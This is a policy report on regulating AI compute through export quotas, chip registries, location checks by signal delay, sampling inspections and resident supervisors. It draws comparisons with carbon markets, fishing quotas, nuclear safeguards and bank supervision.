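None of this was tested in practice. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Industry and several American allies had protested. The quotas are a useful example of drafting, but they provide no evidence that a country quota can be enforced.

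### Half of what American customers receive

The volume limit on H200 sales to China took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The volume limit uses only TPP. For each product, the TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the TPP that American customers have received for use in the United States. Ignoring memory matters little here, because the limit compares quantities of the same chip. If American customers have received 1 million H200s, exports can reach 500,000. The American total counts chips received since the product's launch, including any that customers have since retired.

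The exporter keeps this account and submits it with its licence application. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant figures. The American laboratory that tests a sample from each shipment checks the chips' capabilities but not how many the exporter has sold. To check that number, BIS would need to compare the exporter's sales records with customs declarations and customers' records.

An application that lacks the required certificate faces a presumption of denial. The rule sets no charge for each chip above the limit, although a false certificate could lead to penalties under general export law.

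Export counts can mislead about who has computing power. Financial Express reports that the US approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong had not reached the mainland. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. If all of those chips were licensed exports, they would have required at least 1.2 million sales to American customers and used up the limit without giving mainland companies any computing power. Nvidia's board has since formed a panel to oversee export compliance, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

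### Putting American buyers first

Another way to allocate chips is to decide who gets them first. The GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have required chip makers to certify four things before they exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* lists them:

- They had offered the chips to American buyers first.
- They had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one.
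- They were not giving foreign customers a better price or better terms.
- Foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their own home market.

The chip maker would have kept the account in its order book, and a company that could not certify these points would not have qualified for a licence. Buyers as well as sellers could abuse the second condition. Suppose a company can make 1 million chips and American customers need 800,000. If those customers guard against shortages by ordering a quarter more than they need, their orders reach 1 million and nothing is left to export. A large American AI company could also order chips it did not want, to keep them from a foreign rival. Requiring a deposit that buyers lose if they cancel would make the order book more reliable.

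Negotiators removed the proposal from the defence law for fiscal year 2026. It had support in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Part of the idea remains in the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The claim about capacity is hard to check, because BIS would have to work out what the factory would otherwise have made.

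Banks has since turned to the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the next defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule giving American buyers priority, because any sale to China breaks it and officials do not have to examine an order book. But it gives American buyers no right to the chips.

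### Computing time for researchers

Public research schemes hand out compute instead of limiting it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which offers researchers computing credits from companies and time on public supercomputers. India subsidises the use of private data centres through its IndiaAI Mission, which had secured access to about 38,000 chips by late 2025. The EU helps pay for supercomputers and receives a share of their time in return, including half the time on LUMI in Finland.

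These schemes usually count chip-hours or node-hours, where a node is one server. The computing centre keeps the account, because its scheduling software records every job. When a project has used up its hours, the software can reject its jobs or move them to the back of the queue, so enforcing the limit on users takes almost no extra work.

Keeping an account of computing power is not enough to make a supplier deliver it. Companies joined the American pilot voluntarily, so one could stop offering credits to researchers without breaking any rule. In India's scheme, the government covers up to 40 per cent of the price and users pay the rest, which gives them a reason to check the bill. The EU has a stronger claim because it paid for its share of the machine and has a contract with the host.

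A legal duty to reserve compute should specify quality as well as hours. Otherwise, an operator could offer 10 million chip-hours on old chips, or only at night. Counting in H100-equivalent hours and setting a maximum waiting time would prevent most of this.

### The EU's carbon market

The EU has capped carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. Companies measure their emissions, accredited verifiers check the figures, and each year the companies surrender one allowance for every tonne. They can buy and sell allowances, and an electronic registry records who owns them.

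A company that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, a sum that has risen with inflation since 2013. The authorities publish its name, and the company must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. If an allowance costs €70, a company that evades and gets caught pays €170 per tonne instead of €70. Under the deterrence condition, D > p(D + F), evasion is profitable only if the chance of detection is below about 41 per cent. The duty to make up the shortfall is essential because a €100 fine alone would have been cheaper than compliance in February 2023, when the price of an allowance briefly passed €100.

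Companies responsible for more than 99 per cent of the covered emissions comply each year. By 2024 emissions from power stations and industry under the scheme were about half their 2005 level, though much of that fall had other causes, such as cheaper renewable energy. Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that the market reduced the EU's emissions between 2008 and 2016 by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 per cent, compared with what they would have been without it.

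The scheme began badly because governments set the first caps before they had verified emissions data. The 2005 figures showed that companies had more allowances than they needed, and by the end of 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero. A regulator planning to cap compute should therefore spend at least a year counting chips before setting the cap.

Criminals then exploited the trade in allowances. A trader could buy an allowance from another EU country for €15 without paying value-added tax (VAT), sell it at home for €15 plus €3 of VAT, and disappear with the €3. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2009 that this fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months. Many governments stopped it by making the buyer responsible for the tax. Hackers also stole around 2 million allowances, worth roughly €30 million, in a series of attacks on national registries. The European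 Commission responded by suspending transfers in January 2011. The EU later replaced the national registries with a single one that has stronger security and delays some transfers.

Yearly reports, outside verifiers and a duty to make up any shortfall could all work for chips. If the company in the first example exceeded its cap by 15,000 H100-equivalents for a year, the regulator could lower its cap to 35,000 for the next year. This is a better remedy than a fine alone, but the company would keep any model it had trained with the excess.

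Trading is much less suitable for compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the EU can let companies decide among themselves who cuts emissions. But many rules on compute exist to determine who has it. If universities could sell their reserved hours, an AI company could outbid their researchers, and the reserve would become a cash grant. Making shares non-transferable would prevent this and leave thieves and tax fraudsters with little to steal or resell.

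### Fishing quotas and false catch reports

Under an individual fishing quota, a boat or company has the right to a fixed share of the season's total catch. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries, of which 121 used such quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed when its yearly catch fell below a tenth of its historical maximum. By 2003 about 14 per cent of the fisheries with individual quotas had collapsed, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

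The gap may partly reflect which fisheries adopted quotas, since countries with good data and strong institutions were more likely to adopt them. Catches are also an imperfect guide to how many fish remain. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) compared fisheries around the world and found that catches stayed closer to their targets under individual quotas, but did not find that fish stocks were healthier. The evidence that quotas control reported catches is therefore stronger than the evidence that they restore stocks.

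Even the reports can be false. Between 2002 and 2005, Scottish skippers landed about £63 million of undeclared mackerel and herring, with help from processing factories that had hidden weighing machines. In New England, the authorities compared skippers' reports with those of the dealers who bought the fish. Carlos Rafael owned both a large fleet and a dealership, so he could make the two reports match. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to misreporting about 350 tonnes of fish, much of which he labelled as haddock because he had plenty of quota for it. Undercover tax agents exposed him by posing as buyers for his business.

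Charges for excess catch are hard to set. New Zealand makes fishers pay for each kilogram above their quota. If the charge is too low, they keep fishing and pay it, but if it is too high, they have a reason to throw the extra fish overboard and report nothing. Similarly, a fee on excess compute would act as a price for exceeding the limit if it were too low and encourage concealment if it were too high.

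Chips should be easier to track than fish because a few factories make the advanced ones and each chip can carry a serial number. But a fish is counted only once, when a boat lands it, while a chip can be used for years and change owners several times. The registry would have to record resales, moves and scrapping as well as the first sale. Biologists can also estimate how many fish a sea can replace each year, but governments have no similar natural limit for deciding how much compute to allow.

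Rafael's method would suit any AI company that designs chips and installs them in its own data centres, as Google does, because the same group holds both the seller's and the buyer's records. The regulator would need an outside record, most obviously from the factory that makes the chips. The November rule already requires monthly reports on certain chip shipments to American-owned users in five countries. According to National Law Review, these reports must list the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. If factories reported the same details for every designer, the regulator could compare the number of chips made with the number in the registry and ask the designer to account for any difference.

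## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

A registry can show that a company installed 1,000 chips in Malaysia, but not that they are still there a year later. Even if they are, the company may be renting them to a customer that could not lawfully buy them, or using them to train a model that the rules forbid. A regulator therefore needs separate evidence of where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for.

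What matters most to check depends on the rule. A ban on sending chips to a country mainly requires checking where the chips are. A cap on one company's compute requires checking who uses the chips, wherever they are, and a reserve of compute for medical research also requires checking what they are used for.

### Sales records and customer checks

The cheapest checks come before the sale. The exporter looks up who owns the buyer, compares the names with official lists of restricted companies, and asks what the chips are for. It then considers whether the answer fits the buyer's business. An estate agency that ordered 5,000 AI chips, for example, would need to explain why. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) includes these checks among the methods that could be in place within about a year. They work for any chip, but ownership screening cannot track what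 happens after the sale.

Under the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, a supplier that sells chips without a licence must warn the buyer that the buyer will need one if it later provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. A supplier "knows" about a prohibited use if it is aware that the use is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The supplier therefore can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

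After chips are sold, officials can compare records from different parties. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because two customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently.

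Company records can also reveal gaps. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI), but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) takes these figures from press reports, treats the missing 50,000 as an allegation, and allows that none of them may have gone to China.

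### Inspecting a sample of chips

Site inspection also works for every type of chip. The inspector takes the list of serial numbers that should be at the site, picks some at random, and asks to see those chips working.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95 per cent chance of being there. The chance that all 60 chips in a sample are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so the inspector finds at least one gap about 95 per cent of the time. More generally, if a fraction m is missing and the inspector checks n chips, the chance of finding a gap is

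1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

The chance that an inspector finds a gap by checking a random sample of chips hardly depends on the size of the site, but it falls quickly as the share of missing chips gets smaller. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap, the inspector must check 299 chips if 1 per cent are missing and nearly 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are. At a site with 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks only 60 could easily find them all present even if 1,000 others were missing.

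The calculation also assumes that the operator can't influence the sample or fake the result. Several things can break that assumption:

- The operator knows the date. It can borrow chips from another site and return them afterwards, unless inspectors visit both sites at once.
- The inspector opens whole servers. AI servers often hold eight chips, and smugglers tend to take complete servers. Opening eight servers covers 64 chips but gives only eight independent chances, so the chance of finding a 5 per cent gap falls to about 34 per cent.
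- The list is incomplete. A random sample from the operator's own list will never include a chip that the operator left off.
- The missing chips have convincing replacements. If an inspector recognises only one fake in three, a check of 60 finds the 5 per cent gap about 64 per cent of the time.

US prosecutors say that a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and an accomplice set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in a warehouse to get through a Commerce Department inspection (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). The real servers had already gone to China, according to the indictment. Inspectors can guard against this by having each sampled chip perform a calculation and sign the answer with its built-in key, instead of relying on the chip's label.

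Inspections take a lot of staff time, so Avellar recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. A live video tour takes less time, but the operator could stage it or use AI to fake the footage.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A regulator can check a chip's location more often by measuring how quickly it replies to a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
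2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the greatest possible distance between the server and the chip.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds.

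A quick reply shows that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Avellar suggests starting with these checks and following up any odd results with a video call or a visit.

The method needs no new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has the secure component the method requires. It also reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

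Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the water. The method also can't locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse, and if someone copied the chip's secret key into another device, it would locate that device instead.

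Nvidia already has a tool for checking chips remotely, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software collects data from each server and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chip, it also checks signed proof that the hardware is genuine (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses signal delay, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits.

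The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the world's stock. Nvidia has also promised physical checks after delivery, but it has not said when the software requirement will start. It has also not set a penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Until it sets one, the requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, which the company can relax.

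### Finding out what the chips are doing

A cloud company's billing records already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Software can also guess the type of work from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which such software recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

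Even if no customers disguised their work, many alarms would be false. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 40 of which are AI training, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag 38 training jobs and wrongly flag 48 others. Those results are accurate enough for choosing which customers to question, but not for fining them.

The chip itself could provide better evidence. Some recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. It can produce a signed report, called an attestation, of what software the chip has loaded. The report shows that the software is the declared version, but not that a whole training run followed the rules. Ansari notes that on Nvidia's H100 generation this protection did not yet extend to work spread across several GPUs, while the largest training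 runs use thousands. Nvidia planned wider support for later generations.

Another proposal is a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations. The H100 already has performance counters that designers could adapt, but they were meant for finding faults rather than resisting fraud, and the chip's owner can access them through its software. No working prototype of a secure meter existed when Ansari wrote.

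Using separate monitoring devices would avoid the need to redesign the chips. A network tap could copy the data passing between chips, and a power meter could show how heavily the chips were being used. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but inspectors would need versions that the operator could not tamper with. Suitable taps may still have to be designed.

To inspect the work itself, a regulator could rerun part of it:

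1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of its model and records which data it used next.
2. It gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, so it can't change the copies later.
3. The inspector picks a few stretches of training at random and repeats them on computers that both sides trust.
4. If the results match the saved copies, the company's account of those stretches is probably true.

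The inspector must then check that the company has not left out other work. Running 10,000 chips for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the company accounts for only 5 million, and the power meter shows that the chips were busy throughout, the company has to explain the other 2.2 million. Researchers have published methods for the rerun, but Ansari says they need more research before a regulator could rely on them.

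A company could also split its work between suppliers. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations to train, which a company could in theory spread over 58 jobs of 10²² each. If the reporting threshold were higher than 10²², no supplier would have to report anything, so regulators would have to add up the company's use across all its suppliers.

### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It identifies six approaches, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews.

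| Approach | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed logs of their work | Unsolved technical problems, and a state may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power and other physical sensors | Inspectors check that declared work adds up to total use | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
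| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden work | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal a breach | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden sites | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues argue that each of the six approaches, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and that several together would catch violations that any one of them missed. They describe the six as largely independent, but whistleblowing and interviews are probably less so, because a state can weaken both by frightening its engineers into silence. The three approaches that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues warn that the three technical ones will probably remain possible to evade until there is much more research. Their paper had not been through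 formal peer review.

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close each was to use as of April 2026. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, site power readings, customs data, physical inspection, export controls, cutting off cloud customers |
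| Some engineering needed | Location by signal delay, a chip registry, customer identity checks across suppliers |
| Research needed | Secure meters in chips, proof of how a company trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only if several parties approve it |

These ratings come from a review of published work, not from building or attacking the devices. They show that officials can already check location and customers reasonably well but have much weaker tools for checking use. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers had started in 2026, most of the world's AI chips might have had these meters between 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, so the few companies that make them today could no longer impose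 a standard.

### How many chips have been smuggled

American export controls are the best evidence of how chip rules work in practice. Estimates of smuggling to China are large and very uncertain.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
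| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The earliest estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that estimate, and Epoch AI, a research institute, used part of CNAS's method. The agreement among the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

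Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China. It added up alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated how many sellers there were in China and how much each sold, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000. The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that was detected. Epoch AI's central guess was a quarter, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

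Public allegations covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involved a student with six chips. Two cases, the servers linked to Super Micro Computer and the missing Megaspeed chips, account for about nine-tenths of the total. If the Megaspeed chips turned out to be in storage, the total would fall by more than a third.

### Prosecutions, budgets and foreign clouds

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Sun and two others over the server scheme. They say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Sun, a contractor for Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four charges, including conspiracy to break export controls and to obstruct justice. The other defendants, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, have not pleaded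 guilty, and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company has cut ties with all three, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

According to the indictment, the scheme began in about October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. Prosecution may deter other brokers but does not recover the servers.

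Companies can also settle, as the chip-design company Cadence did in July 2025, when it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Cadence sold the university chip-design tools, not AI chips, between 2015 and 2021. The case is therefore evidence that the US government can punish a large supplier, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly.

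BIS, which enforces the export controls, has few resources for this work. CNAS put the bureau's total budget at $191 million in 2025, with about $55 million for export enforcement, and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported schemes. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar doubts that even this would be enough, because BIS also uses outdated technology. He suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checks, but no such system exists yet. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports.

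More inspectors would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a location check would show those chips where the exporter said they would be. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China. A Chinese customer could use chips in a data centre there without moving them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), mostly from Chinese chip makers and foreign clouds.

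The customer checks in the November rule are meant to catch this. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If officials in both countries shared their figures, they could look for sites that used far less electricity than their imported chips would need. Low power use would be a reason to visit a site, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had removed the chips, because they might only be switched off.

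### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory. It would tell the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the same pending defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act, and Eastland notes that Congress has passed such a defence bill every year for half a century.

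The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), companies could comply with this version through periodic inspections or stock counts instead of building location tracking or remote shut-off into their chips, and the Commerce Department could waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

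In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator could prepare for each visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the sampling arithmetic supports the point. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its detailed rules. The department would have a year from enactment to impose the security requirement. Under the committee's wording, the requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer, but not to chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

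The industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that nobody put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia's decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but does not show that the tool can withstand a determined smuggler.

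### What nuclear inspectors missed

Checking a state is harder than checking a company, because a state can turn inspectors away at the border. The closest long-running example is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements, seals and camera footage.

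Iraq showed the weakness of relying on declarations. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had run part of the programme in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

In North Korea the inspectors did find a problem. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium. When the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verification had worked, but the IAEA had no power to make North Korea admit its inspectors.

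The IAEA responded to these cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran and Syria had not done so when outsiders exposed their hidden sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007 that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor.

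Baker and colleagues divide the AI problem in the same way. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state had described its declared work accurately and that it had no hidden data centres. Sampling chips or rerunning training helps only with declared sites, so finding hidden ones requires customs data, satellite pictures, intelligence and people willing to talk.

Declared chips should be easier to account for than nuclear material, because they can be counted one by one and have serial numbers. At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, small measurement errors and losses over 25 years left 206 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, a figure officials later cut to 59 kilograms by revising their calculations. Hidden chips may be harder to find than hidden nuclear material, though, because they leave no radioactive traces. A large AI data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of power, but from outside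 it may look much like one that runs weather forecasts.

Developers may also eventually need fewer large sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models, which are far larger. If it can, inspectors will have to find many small sites instead of a few big ones.

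### Privacy, security and misuse

Companies object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets and see their customers' data. Baker and colleagues propose using computers that both sides have secured to analyse the evidence, and checking only work that takes thousands of chips, which would spare smaller users. Ansari thinks this can reduce the conflict but not remove it, because inspectors can verify less when they have less access. Location checks intrude least, since they need to reveal only which chip replied and how long it took.

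Any monitoring system also gives hackers something to attack, and a remote off-switch would be an especially attractive target. Foreign buyers may suspect that a chip has an off-switch even when it doesn't. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Governments can partly address this concern by keeping location checks separate from any power to disable a chip. Nvidia has also made the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' servers open source, so customers can inspect its code, though they still have to trust the Nvidia service that receives their data.

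The hardest objection is that a government could misuse its control over chips to punish rivals or silence critics at home. The United States, whose companies design most of the chips, would hold much of that control. Ansari notes that the IAEA, by contrast, works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't switch off their reactors. One proposal would require several governments to agree before any chip could be disabled remotely. This would make abuse harder, but if agreement had to be unanimous, a government sheltering smugglers could block action against them. A majority vote would avoid that problem, but every country would have to accept that others could switch off its computers.

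## Supervising a few companies that know more than the regulator

Most methods of checking profits and chips rely on evidence that the company holds or can influence. Its accountants write the contracts between its affiliates, its engineers decide what a server records, and its managers often know when an inspector is coming. The regulator must also hire from the same small group of specialists as the company, which can pay far more.

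A regulator in this position can fail for different reasons. The table uses the example of the invented AI company that pays its foreign affiliate a $30 billion licence fee to shrink its profit.

| Problem | What happens | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of information | Officials can't tell whether the fee is fair | Staff on site, outside records, insiders who report |
| Regulatory capture | Officials could challenge the fee but don't, because they have come to share the company's outlook or hope to work there | Rotation, written records, second reviews, limits on later jobs |
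| Dependence on goodwill | Officials see the contract only because the company chose to show it | A legal power to demand documents and enter premises |

The remedies can conflict. Officials who work in a company's offices learn more about it, but they may also come to like the people there or want to work for them, so they can be captured without being bribed. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warns that regulators may avoid decisions that would harm relationships they have come to value.

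### What small numbers make possible

An authority could easily afford a permanent team for each company. If each official cost $300,000 a year, teams of 100 for five companies would cost $150 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the $8 billion that the invented company alone would owe under a 20 per cent levy on its true profit.

The authority could also ask every company the same question at once. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does this in "horizontal" reviews of several banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Five companies are too few for statistical analysis, but comparing them can still expose an unusual claim. If four developers spread the cost of their chips over five years and the fifth spreads it over two, the fifth will report much lower profit at first and should have to explain its choice. Comparison won't expose a trick that all five use.

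Rivals have a reason to help the regulator, because a company that obeys a cap on compute loses ground to one that exceeds it. American customs law already relies on this motive. Under the Enforce and Protect Act of 2015, a domestic manufacturer can report an importer it suspects of evading anti-dumping duties, and officials have 15 working days to decide whether to investigate. An AI regulator could accept complaints on similar terms.

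Complaints from rivals would be most useful on matters that outsiders can see, such as a cloud company renting out more chips than it has declared. Rivals know much less about each other's internal contracts. They may also make false accusations to cause trouble, and they have little reason to report a loophole they use themselves.

### Examiners who work inside banks

The oversight of large American banks is the closest model for permanent supervision. The Bank Policy Institute, the banks' lobby group, says that hundreds of examiners oversee each of the largest banks and that some are based permanently at every large bank.

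The clearest evidence that this kind of work matters comes from 1983, when a regional supervisor of savings and loan institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of its 48 supervision staff left, and the two remaining field agents had to monitor almost 500 institutions. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) found that those institutions then made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. Similar institutions under another supervisor did not, so the loss of staff was probably the cause. But the case provides little evidence on whether resident examiners do better than visiting ones.

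Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*. They studied 25,245 examinations of American bank holding companies and tried to predict each rating from earlier ratings, accounts and market data. Their model explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings. They took the unexplained part as a sign of what examiners added through private information or judgement.

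The gap was larger for on-site examinations than for remote ones, by about 12 per cent of the average gap. This difference came mainly from privately held banks. Visits mattered little at listed banks, because investors already know a lot about them. Resident inspectors might therefore be most useful at AI companies that have not yet sold shares to the public. However, some examiners were consistently tougher than others, so part of the gap reflects the examiner rather than the bank. An AI regulator should have a second team review any finding that could cost a company billions.

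Supervision also affects how companies prepare their accounts. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examined an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's remote monitoring of banks and found that the affected banks then managed their reported earnings more. Banks usually want to report higher profits, while a company that owes a levy on profit wants to report lower ones, but both can use the same discretion in the accounting rules.

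Even well-informed supervisors may fail to act. GAO reports that American regulators had found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but took no enforcement action before both banks failed in March 2023. GAO has suggested that Congress require early action when a bank crosses set thresholds. An AI rule could do the same by requiring the regulator to issue an order if, say, a company could not explain 5 per cent of its missing chips within 60 days, which would make it harder for an official under the industry's influence to delay.

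Bank regulators use several other defences against capture. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks, moves lead examiners to a different bank every five years, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). But its examiners did not have to record important conversations with bankers, and agency policy told them to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations.

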